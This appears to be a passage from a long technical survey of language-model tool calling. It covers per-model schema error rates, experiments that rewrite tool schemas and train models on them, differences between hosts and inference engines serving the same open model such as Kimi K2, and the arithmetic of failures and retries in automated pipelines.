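| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 120.4 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 5.0% | 151.2 | 13.4 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.7% | 137.6 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 33.3% | 130.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 36.7% | 126.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 11.7% | 140.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 15.0% | 146.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
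| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 213.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 150.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3% | 152.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.0% | 101.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 also averaged 2.0 calls per puzzle in the wrong format, for example without the tool's ID. The other ten models averaged 0.0.

Some comparisons change when errors are counted per call instead of per puzzle. MiniMax-M2 made more missing-argument errors per puzzle than GPT-5, but it also made more calls, so their rates per call are about equal. GPT-5.4 made more than three times as many of these errors per puzzle as Claude Opus 4.6, but less than twice as many per call. The true rates are somewhat higher for every model, because the call counts seem to include inspections, which the error counts leave out, but this difference can't explain a thirtyfold gap between GPT-5 and Claude.

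GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 reached similar rates of missing-argument errors, but from different starting points. On the easiest puzzles, GPT-5 made 12.5 of these errors per 100 calls. MiniMax-M2 made about one, and its rate rose with each level of difficulty. Guo and colleagues suggest that both models fail to list every argument as tool schemas grow more complex, but puzzles of every difficulty draw on the same library of tools, so the individual schemas shouldn't get harder. The number of results a model has to track clearly does grow.

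A model that calls a tool before it has all the inputs can either leave an argument out or guess a value. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from ByteDance, made 45.1% of its calls to dependent tools too early, compared with 35.9% for MiniMax-M2, yet it rarely left out an argument, presumably because it guessed the values. A schema check catches a missing argument but not a guessed value of the right type, so a low count in this table can partly reflect guessing.

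Solving the puzzles also required carrying results correctly from one tool to the next, which was harder than making well-formed calls. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same low error rate, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than three times as many puzzles.

### Changes from one version to the next

Between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, missing arguments per puzzle fell by about 90% or more at each of the four difficulty levels both models ran on, and calls in the wrong format disappeared.

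The reason for the malformed calls is less clear. GPT-5 solved only 56.7% of the easiest puzzles, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B solved 60.0%. A harness poorly suited to GPT-5, or a low reasoning setting, could have caused both the low score and some of the malformed calls.

Kimi seems to have moved in the opposite direction, from 1.9 missing arguments per puzzle with Kimi-K2 to 6.2 with Kimi-K2.5. Correcting for calls barely changes the gap. But at difficulty 15, Kimi-K2.5 made fewer of these errors than Kimi-K2, 0.2 against 0.8. It also solved far more puzzles at every difficulty level.

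A jump from 0.2 to 6.2 between neighbouring levels may come from a few runs with many repeated errors. An average of 6.2 means 372 errors in 60 puzzles, and four runs with 90 repeated errors each would account for 360 of them. The averages can't show whether this happened, so the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is much better established than the decline from Kimi-K2 to Kimi-K2.5.

### One action in several schemas

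A puzzle tests planning and tool syntax together. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the schema. They wrote 168 functions for 12 domains, such as home heating, calendars and car windows, and 2,748 requests that need an average of 2.8 function calls each. They then rewrote the tools in 31 ways, for a total of 32 schemas including the original.

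Every schema allows the same actions. Software translates each valid call back into a call to the original function, so the scoring never changes. A model solves a task only if it performs all the required actions and no others. If a call breaks the current schema, the software rejects it with an error message and the model can try again.

Suppose a user wants the upstairs heating set to 21 degrees. In the original schema, this takes one simple call:

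```
set_thermostat {"zone": "upstairs", "mode": "heat", "temperature": 21}
```

A nested schema puts the same arguments inside another object:

```
set_thermostat {"options": {"zone": "upstairs", "mode": "heat", "temperature": 21}}
```

A merged schema replaces all 13 heating functions with one tool. The function's name becomes an argument, and the other arguments carry it as a prefix:

```
execute {
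  "operation": "set_thermostat",
  "set_thermostat::zone": "upstairs",
  "set_thermostat::mode": "heat",
  "set_thermostat::temperature": 21
}
```

A transaction schema spreads the action over five calls. The first returns a handle, here `t1`, which the model has to copy into the others. Nothing happens to the heating until the last call:

```
begin_set_thermostat {}
set_set_thermostat_zone {"txn_id": "t1", "zone": "upstairs"}
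set_set_thermostat_mode {"txn_id": "t1", "mode": "heat"}
set_set_thermostat_temperature {"txn_id": "t1", "temperature": 21}
commit_set_thermostat {"txn_id": "t1"}
```

The remaining kinds of rewrite split a tool into several (such as one for each heating mode), rename it, delete its description, reorder its arguments, or add one of two preliminary steps. In one, the model must first exchange the word "upstairs" for a handle. In the other, called schema discovery, the list of tools omits `set_thermostat`, so the model has to ask which functions exist before it can call one.

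Three thermostat changes take 3 calls in the original schema and 15 with transactions. A model that got each call right 90% of the time and could not repair mistakes would finish 73% of such tasks in the original schema but only 21% with transactions.

### How much the schema matters

Across all models and schemas, success ranged from zero to 97%. Gemma 4 12B alone covered most of that range, solving 79% of the tasks with the original tools and none with the merged tools shown above. The zero and 97% results probably come from different models, since none of the nine open models scored above 84% with the original schema.

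Liu and colleagues also tried two other ways of passing arguments to a merged tool. One keeps the `operation` field and puts the arguments, without prefixes, in an object that all the functions share. The other drops the `operation` field and gives each function its own object, so the model chooses a function by filling in that function's object. The table shows the original score and the change in percentage points for each kind of merged tool.

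| Model | Original schema | Merged, prefixed arguments | Merged, shared object | Merged, object per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | −22 | −41 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
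| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83% | −4 | −61 | −6 |

Liu and colleagues report a median loss of 19 points from merging with prefixed arguments, although their figures for individual models give a median of 17. The losses range from 1 to 79 points, so neither median describes a typical model. Gemma 4 12B can't use the version that the Qwen3.5 models handle almost perfectly, but it loses only 3 points when each function has its own object.

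Every model did worse with the shared object, perhaps not only because of its form. The object lists the arguments of all 13 functions together, without the prefixes that had been the only indication of which function each argument belongs to. The schema therefore allows the same actions but gives the model less information. JSON-RPC and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, use calls of this shape.

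Performance also depends on which functions share a tool. When the researchers merged all 168 functions into 12 tools, Llama 3.1 8B solved 60% of the tasks if each tool contained related functions and 14% if the functions were grouped at random. Giving the tools meaningful names instead of `group_01` to `group_12` changed each model's score by at most 10 points.

Smaller rewrites had little effect. Nesting the arguments of a single tool, reordering them or deleting descriptions changed each open model's score by at most 4 points. Meaningless function names such as `fn_1748c5` cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54% to 27%, but lowered the others' scores by no more than 3 points. Splitting tools was also mostly harmless. Transactions and schema discovery, by contrast, brought the scores of many of the older models close to zero, though the two Qwen3.5 models handled both.

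The two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, ran once each on 13 of the schemas. Each scored 32 points higher on its best schema than on its worst. With 2,748 tasks, a score has a standard error below 1 point, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

Both models did worst with schemas that list all 168 functions, whereas the original schema lists only the 13 to 18 functions in the relevant domain. Qwen3-4B fell from 77% to 71% when it saw the full list under the original names, and adding a prefix to each name lowered its score by only one more point. Some of the 32-point spread therefore probably comes from the difficulty of choosing from a long list. Liu and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model, so their results can't be used to rank the main American developers.

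They also rewrote the tools of four public benchmarks. On BFCL, a test of function calling, merging all the tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73% to 6%, although a full merge had lowered it by only 1 point in the main experiment. In the benchmark runs, the software dropped invalid calls without an error message and gave the model no second attempt, so the loss would probably be smaller in a normal harness.

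### Loud and silent failures

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed tasks into seven failure modes. The first four produce a visible sign, such as an error or a misdirected call. The last three are silent because every call is valid, even though the wrong thing happens.

| Failure mode | Kind | What it could look like with the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Livelock | Loud | The model keeps retrying until it reaches the turn limit |
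| Broken transaction | Loud | It writes the zone and temperature but never commits them |
| Rejected and stuck | Loud | It calls `set_thermostat` when only `execute` exists, and doesn't recover |
| Wrong class | Loud | It sends the request to the merged tool for the car |
| Too few actions | Silent | It heats upstairs but skips the basement, which the user also mentioned |
| Too many actions | Silent | It also changes the heating downstairs |
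| Wrong arguments | Silent | It sets 12 degrees |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the type of failure depends on the schema, and its frequency depends on the model. With fully merged tools, models mostly had their calls rejected and got stuck. With transactions, they mostly failed by mishandling handles, and with schema discovery, by passing wrong arguments without triggering an error.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, since only a schema with transactions can produce a broken transaction. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-7B are exceptions to the pattern because their error profiles persist when the schema changes. Gemma 4 12B went into livelock with any merged tool, and Qwen2.5-7B performed too many actions with almost every schema.

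The labels are rough. Software assigned them by checking the modes in the order of the table, so a task that ended in livelock after several wrong arguments counts as livelock. Three language models labelled a sample of 150 failures without seeing the software's labels. For the five modes they could recognise from the text, their majority label matched the software's 77% of the time.

### The right action in the wrong form

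Many failures with merged tools were purely formal. Liu and colleagues reran the tasks and let the software carry out any invalid call it could translate into an original function, so a call to `set_thermostat` worked even if `execute` was the only tool.

With fully merged tools, this leniency raised Qwen3-30B's success by 69 points, nearly all of the 70 it had lost. Qwen3-4B recovered 38 of its 41 points. Both models had usually chosen the right action, but they kept using the function's own name as the tool name, although the schema listed it only as a value of `operation`. Gemma 4 12B and the Qwen3.5 models gained almost nothing from the leniency.

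Executing invalid calls can also lower a model's success rate. When all 168 functions were merged into 12 tools, one for each group of related functions, Qwen2.5-14B's success rate was 13 percentage points lower if the software executed its invalid calls than if it rejected them. Rejection probably helped because the error message gave the model a chance to revise a call that was wrong in content as well as form.

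Constrained decoding that forced only the first call to fit the merged schema raised Qwen3-30B from 7% to 74% and Gemma 4 12B from 0% to 50%, but it lowered the small Qwen3.5-4B by 12 points. Adding one sentence of instructions raised Qwen3-4B from 36% to 64% with merged tools and from 7% to 52% with schema discovery.

Neither remedy helped much with transactions. The instruction raised Qwen3-4B's score by 6 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by 11. A transaction can fail even if every call in it fits the schema, for example because the model never commits it.

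Quick trials are a poor test of whether a model can use a schema. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction rules on 97% of simple, isolated instructions but solved only 28% of the real tasks when using them. Fresh requests didn't trigger the stray keys in Pi either. Running about 100 real tasks per schema ranked the schemas much more reliably, and the average rank correlation with the full results was 0.81.

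### Training on one schema or several

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B in two ways: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate correct calls, and reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for good attempts of its own. The 2,000 training requests used either the original schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas, including the five in this table. The last four columns show the change in percentage points.

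| Schema | Untrained | Imitation, original schema | Imitation, mixture | Reinforcement, original schema | Reinforcement, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Exchange a value for a handle | 77% | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

Training on the original tools did little to fix the model's poor performance on the difficult schemas. Training on the mixture fixed it with both imitation and reinforcement learning, but imitation lowered scores on the schemas the model already handled well. Reinforcement learning on the mixture raised scores on all five schemas.

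Liu and colleagues conclude that training repairs performance on a schema only if that schema appears in the training data. Their table supports this as a rule of thumb, but "only" is too strong. In another of their runs, imitation of transactions alone raised success with fully merged tools from 37% to 75%, and with schema discovery from 7% to 35%, although neither schema was in that training set.

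Such transfer was hard to predict. In a separate test with a different mixture, scores rose by 8.8 points on new combinations of familiar rewrites but fell by 2.4 on new kinds of rewrite. On the four public benchmarks, reinforcement learning on the mixture raised scores by an average of 3 points for the rewritten schemas in the mixture and 0.3 points for the others.

One set of runs nearly tests Ronacher's theory that a forgiving harness caused the Pi regression. Three copies of Qwen3-4B were trained with reinforcement learning on transactions only. The environment rejected one copy's invalid calls with an explanation, rejected another's without one, and carried out the third's whenever it could. All three reached 74% to 76% on transactions. On schema discovery, which was not part of their training, the first two reached 49% and the third 8%, about where it had started.

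This fits the theory, but each figure comes from a single run. A fourth copy also had its invalid calls rejected, yet reached only 11% with schema discovery. It was rewarded only for exact success, while the usual reward also gave partial credit and deducted points for breaking the protocol. Rejecting invalid calls may therefore help little unless those calls also lower the reward.

### Two other training studies

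Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on simulated household chores. The models learned 13 tools and then met two rewritten versions, one with new names and one with the tools merged into five. Going to a drawer looks like this in the original, renamed and merged schemas:

```
Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
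ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The researchers also varied the harness during both training and testing. The basic harness describes each tool in a single line. The rich harness explains when each tool works, and at every step lists the usable tools and the object the model is carrying. In the table, GRPO and GiGPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and GiGPO also assigns credit to individual steps. The figures are the shares of chores that Qwen2.5-7B completed.

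| Training | Harness | Original tools | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| GRPO | Basic | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| GiGPO | Basic | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| None | Rich | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

Before training, the model did better with the merged tools than with the originals, so the merged schema wasn't harder in itself. After GRPO training in the basic harness, the model did much worse with the merged tools than it had before. The training had apparently made its skill depend on the original calls.

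With GiGPO and the basic harness, 81.2% of the calls to merged tools were invalid. The model invented names such as `GoToLocation`, which is in none of the three schemas. A model trained in a harness of intermediate detail called `navigate_to` as if it were a tool, the same mistake the Qwen3 models made in the thermostat experiment. In the rich harness, 95.7% of the calls had a valid form.

These models had trained in an environment that rejected invalid calls and deducted a small amount from the reward for each one. They still didn't learn to read a new schema, so training in a strict harness doesn't always prevent this kind of failure, at least when the penalty is so small.

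*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu et al., 2026) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, using 12 tools for looking up places. Renaming the key that holds a call's arguments hardly affected either model. But changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` cut the imitation-trained model's accuracy from about 82% to 67%, while the reinforcement-learning model stayed at 91%. Both models did badly when the tools' dependencies ran in the opposite order from training.

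All three studies found that a high score with the training schema is a poor predictor of the score with a rewritten one. They also found that after reinforcement learning, models perform well with renamed tools but much less well with regrouped tools or a different order of steps. The two studies that tried both methods found reinforcement learning less damaging than imitation.

The studies differ on the remedy. Liu and colleagues recommend training on the rewritten schemas. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a rich harness brought the GiGPO-trained model to 69.6% with merged tools it had never seen, 34 points above the untrained model. Lv and colleagues mixed altered tool names, descriptions and feedback into the imitation data, which cut the loss caused by misleading tool descriptions from 50.4 points to 4.1. The altered names and descriptions alone cut the loss caused by reversed dependencies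 from 28.0 points to 10.6.

Training can therefore help a model use a schema it has never seen, apparently when it makes the model rely on the tool descriptions more than on remembered calls. The models trained in these studies were all Qwen models with three to seven billion parameters. Frontier developers can train on far more tools, which should help, but GPT-6 Luna's 32-point spread suggests that the problem remains.

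## The same Kimi model on different hosts

A tool call can also fail because of the software that runs the model. Guo and colleagues avoided most such failures in their escape-room results, including the error counts for Kimi, by using official APIs. But anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on other servers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 companies, or hosts, that sold access to DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025.

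A host's chat template builds the prompt from the conversation and the list of tools. An inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, then generates the reply token by token. Finally, a parser converts any tool call in the reply into structured data for the harness. A fault in any of the three can look like a mistake by the model.

### How Moonshot tests hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, heard many complaints about Kimi K2's tool calls and saw large differences between hosts. Its test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends the same 4,000 requests to each host. It measures schema accuracy, which is the share of the host's tool calls that fit the tool schema, and how closely the host matches Moonshot's own service in deciding when to call a tool.

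Let TP be the number of requests on which both services call a tool, FP the number on which only the host does, and FN the number on which only Moonshot's service does. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on four out of ten requests and the host calls one on five, and three of those requests are the same. The host's precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.67. If four of the host's five calls fit the schema, its schema accuracy is 80%.

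Even a perfect host would not reach an F1 of 100%, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. When Moonshot reran its own service, F1 averaged 84% for K2-0905, the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, and 76% for the reasoning model K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% for K2-0905 and above 73% for K2 Thinking.

F1 measures how closely a host matches Moonshot's service, not quality, so a host loses points for a sensible call that Moonshot's service failed to make. The useful range of scores is also narrow. For K2 Thinking, a broken host that called a tool on every request would score 66%, only 7 points below the threshold.

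### Results by host

Moonshot ran these tests on 15 November 2025, so they don't describe the hosts today. The table shows only some of the results. vLLM and SGLang are the open-source engines themselves.

| Service | K2-0905: tool calls | K2-0905: schema accuracy | K2 Thinking: tool calls | K2 Thinking: schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 1,703 | 100% |
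| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 2,071 | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | 1,299 | 100% | 1,778 | 96.5% |
| SiliconFlow | 1,305 | 99.8% | 2,119 | 99.0% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | 3,657 | 83.0% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | 2,128 | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1% | 1,874 | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,277 | 72.4% | 1,878 | 95.7% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 1,893 | 84.6% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | not listed | not listed |
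| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | not listed | not listed |

K2-0905 appears to break tool schemas in anywhere from none to more than a quarter of its calls, depending on the host. A host's good result with one model doesn't carry over to the next. DeepInfra had no schema errors with K2-0905 but 271 with K2 Thinking.

Schema accuracy misses some badly broken services. All of Groq's calls were valid, but its F1 was only 69.5%, which means it made about 805 of the 1,274 calls that Moonshot's service made. Chutes's F1 of 68.1% with K2 Thinking implies that it instead made nearly all of the expected calls plus about 1,750 others.

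Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so independent evidence matters. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many hosts, checks every tool call it handles. Clark (2025) reports in *Provider Variance* that hosts of the same model differ much more in how often and how accurately they call tools than standard benchmarks suggest.

### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer ran Moonshot's test on a fresh vLLM installation and tracked down the failures. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls with no schema errors. The vLLM installation made 248, of which 218 were valid.

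The worst fault was in the prompt. Kimi's template ends the prompt with markers that open the assistant's turn, but only if the engine passes it a setting called `add_generation_prompt`. For security, vLLM passes only the settings that a template explicitly declares. Kimi's template accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM silently dropped it. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The developer found the cause by building the prompt separately and sending it to vLLM as finished text, which fixed most of the failures. Moonshot then declared the setting in its files.

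Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. The text part of such a message is often empty, and vLLM converted the empty string into a list. Kimi's template expected a string, so it printed the list into the prompt as literal text:

```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

The model had to continue from a conversation littered with this code. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

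The remaining fault was in the parser. Kimi gives every call an ID, which should look like the first line here, but the model sometimes wrote the second:

```
functions.search:2
search:2
```

vLLM's parser read the tool's name from the part after the full stop. With no full stop it raised an error and threw away the whole call, even if the arguments were correct. The model seems to have picked up the short form from old calls in the conversation. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming all old IDs before the model sees them, and Moonshot advises hosts to do the same. Correcting the prompts also made the bad IDs rarer.

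The report doesn't count the effect of each fix separately, but together the fixes raised the number of valid calls from 218 to 1,007 according to its table, or 971 according to its text, perhaps from a different run. The table's figures match Moonshot's November results for vLLM. Precision was 82.0% and recall 85.2%, which correspond to 1,086 calls that vLLM shared with Moonshot's service, 239 that only vLLM made and 188 that it missed. The F1 of 83.6% is about what Moonshot's service scores against itself, so vLLM now called tools at the right times.

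However, schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76% after the repairs. The first installation had made so few calls that few could be invalid. Schema accuracy alone would therefore have made the repairs look harmful.

The developer attributes the remaining 318 errors to the model itself. Kimi sometimes called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available, such as an image generator. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that uses constrained decoding to block the names of undeclared tools, and vLLM had no equivalent. That probably also explains why SGLang and four hosts all had schema accuracy between 72% and 73%.

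Moonshot's perfect score therefore belongs to the model and the Enforcer together.

### Faults that look like disobedience

Similar faults have affected other models at every stage of serving. Faults in prompt assembly are the hardest to notice, because developers rarely see the final prompt. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports that some programs send an empty reasoning field with old messages, and that Kimi K2.5's template printed the empty value as a word. The Chinese developer MiniMax publishes a test that checks whether hosts sort the keys in a tool schema alphabetically, because sorting can make complicated schemas harder for its models to follow.

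Wrong sampling settings can make a model ignore instructions. The top-k setting, for example, restricts each choice to the *k* most likely tokens. When MiniMax ran its M2.1 model on vLLM without top-k, the model replied in the required language in 60% of checks, compared with 90% with it. The number of checks was probably small, since most of the published scores are multiples of ten.

A host can also fail to apply the requested reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a mathematics test of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on which Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% while most hosts scored 93.3%. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for high effort. After an update, it also scored 93.3%.

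Users often blame differences between hosts on compressed weights, which take fewer bits to store and so save memory. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, says OpenRouter has seen no measurable effect on tool calls from this compression alone, and that parsers are more often at fault. OpenRouter may be biased because it depends on good relations with its hosts, but the claim fits Kimi's results, where none of the identified faults involved the weights. Extreme compression is different: CompactifAI, which specialises in it, scored 36.7% on the mathematics test.

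Parsing faults are the easiest to mistake for disobedience. Each model family writes tool calls in its own notation. If the server has no parser for that notation, the call arrives as ordinary text, the harness runs nothing, and a voice assistant may read the markup aloud to a customer (Wilson, 2026, *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*). A correct call in the visible text is good evidence that the server, rather than the model, is at fault. Wilson's company, LiveKit, sells hosting that includes the right parsers.

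Sometimes the model and the software both contribute to a failure. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports an initial score of 42% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 62% OpenAI had reported. At a high temperature, the model occasionally wrote one of its special markers in the wrong place. The server then made the marker part of the tool's name, and the harness rejected the call. The model could not see the stray marker, so it responded as if it had misused the tool. In one case it stopped trying to read the file it needed.

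The researchers changed the server to report such replies as errors, which made their harness request a new reply, and the score rose to 64.6%. Gupta and colleagues call the original problem an interface failure. That is fair for most of the lost points, since one bad token should not ruin a whole task, but the model produced the misplaced marker, and the fix works by having the model generate another reply.

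Reasoning creates a similar ambiguity. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B on vLLM failed in 17 of 75 runs with reasoning on and in 1 of 75 with it off. It typically failed by planning the required call in its reasoning and then ending its turn without making it. The paper attributes this to vLLM's template handling. Fireworks saw Kimi K2.5 stop in the same way and fixed it by blocking the end marker during reasoning, as Moonshot's own service does.

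### Moonshot's wider test suite

In April 2026 Moonshot released a broader suite with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that misused sampling settings caused many of the poor scores that users had reported. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when Kimi reasons. The suite has six parts:

- A preliminary check confirms that the host enforces the required sampling settings.
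- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images, catches basic faults in image handling.
- MMMU Pro tests how the host prepares more varied images.
- AIME 2025, a set of hard mathematics problems, requires long answers, which expose memory faults and damage from compression.
- The tool-call test measures F1 and schema accuracy as before.
- SWE-bench tests a full coding agent, but Moonshot has not published this part.

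A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, but it can still miss faults. Fireworks notes that the tool-call test runs with reasoning off, so it would not catch a model that stops halfway through its reasoning.

### How much hosts matter for other models

MiniMax's results show that hosts don't always differ much. In February 2026, its own service scored 97.3% for schema accuracy with M2.5, and four other hosts scored between 96.2% and 98.7%. The exception was GMICloud, which a month earlier scored 84.6% with M2.1 and returned no usable reply to 16% of requests, even with up to ten attempts.

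The effects were larger when OpenRouter began steering tool requests away from hosts with poor records in March 2026. Error rates for the Chinese models GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 fell from about 8% to about 1%, and the rate for gpt-oss-120b fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. These figures compare live traffic over a few days, so part of the drop may be due to a change in what users asked for.

OpenRouter's error rate also misses some failures. According to OpenRouter's documentation page *Auto Exacto*, the rate covers only requests in which the model finished by making a tool call, and it doesn't count calls that the parser left as plain text. Most of the failures in the first vLLM installation would not have appeared in it.

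Differences between hosts tend to be largest just after a model's release, while engines still lack the right templates and parsers. Epoch AI found that hosts served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3. Early comparisons are therefore likely to underrate new open models.

### Faults in closed services

Closed models have fewer hosts, but hosting faults can affect them too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's output in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, according to InfoQ, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests in the worst hour. The Decoder reports that some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and that Anthropic took too long to notice. Anyone who tested Claude's syntax in those weeks could have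 mistaken server faults for model errors.

The route a request takes can also affect the output, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7's edits on Bedrock and Vertex. In *Same model, different provider, different structured output*, Costa spent hours adjusting a prompt for Gemini 3 Flash before finding that OpenRouter was sending requests to different upstream services. One of them consistently failed to extract certain fields when earlier assistant messages contained lists. Kimi's template had also mishandled a list in an earlier message, though it is unclear whether the cause was the same.

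### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers normally test a closed model through its developer's service, which may clean up the conversation, block bad tokens or silently retry. They often test open models through a third-party host or their own installation, which may do none of this and may add faults. A gap between Claude and Kimi in such a test could come from the models, the services or both.

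The effect can be large even without an obvious bug. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study by Pape and colleagues that changed only the inference engine. One model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. Among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

For a comparison of developers, a study should at least:

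- name the host, the engine and its version, and the exact version of the weights and chat template, because Kimi's results changed when Moonshot updated its template files
- keep each model on one host throughout a run, since a routing service may otherwise switch hosts between requests
- use the developer's recommended sampling settings and check that the host applies them
- state whether the service enforces tool schemas, and test with enforcement on and off where possible
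- save the raw output from before parsing, and count missing calls, unparsed calls and schema errors separately
- count failures of the service separately too, including the error messages that, as Li, He and colleagues found, some hosts label as successful replies
- run open models on the developer's own service as well, to see how much of a gap comes from the host

With closed models, outsiders can switch strict mode on and off, but they can't see the final prompt, the raw tokens or any silent repairs. A test of GPT or Claude therefore measures the whole service rather than the model alone, and the fairest comparison is with Kimi on Moonshot's own API with the Enforcer running. Measuring how well Kimi itself learned to follow a tool schema requires a correctly configured installation without the Enforcer, and outsiders can't set up an equivalent for GPT or Claude.

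## What malformed output costs an automated pipeline

A person using a chatbot can ask again when a reply is wrong. An automated pipeline may make hundreds of calls with nobody watching, and each call usually depends on the ones before it, so even a small failure rate per call can stop most runs.

### How failures and retries add up

Let *p* be the chance that a call is malformed, and suppose that one malformed call ends the run. If failures are independent, a run of *n* calls survives with probability

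(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a pipeline makes 100 calls, failures are independent, and one malformed output ends the run, 37% of runs finish at a 1% failure rate per call and 90% finish at 0.1%. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore more than doubles the number of finished runs, though a benchmark would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

Most harnesses retry a rejected call. With up to *r* retries, the run ends only if all *r* + 1 attempts at a call fail. If the attempts are independent, the formula becomes

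(1 − *p*^(*r* + 1))^*n*

The table uses *p* = 20%, roughly the failure rate in the troublesome Pi session, and 50 calls.

| Retries allowed | Runs that survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 92% |

Three retries can make even a very unreliable model usable if each attempt fails independently, and the average call still takes only 1.25 attempts. Suppose instead that 1% of calls always fail and the other 99% fail on 19.2% of attempts. The average failure rate is still 20%, but only 57% of runs succeed with three retries, and only 61% would succeed with unlimited retries.

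### Retrying with the failed attempt in view

Some calls are harder than others, but a first failure can also make a second more likely, because a harness normally leaves the failed call and its error message in the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four candidate calls, the models assigned the faulty one a probability of 0.06 before it had failed and 0.54 afterwards.

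The models were mostly copying text that was now in their context. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Models this small are a poor guide to frontier models, which may copy much less.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a formula for retries that are less likely to succeed than the first attempt. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *a* and each later one with probability *b*, then the chance of success within *K* attempts is

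*a* + (1 − *a*) × [1 − (1 − *b*)^(*K* − 1)]

Yang applies the formula to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula gives 81.2% when *b* is 11.3%, but Yang chose that value to match the result, so the fit is not evidence for the theory.

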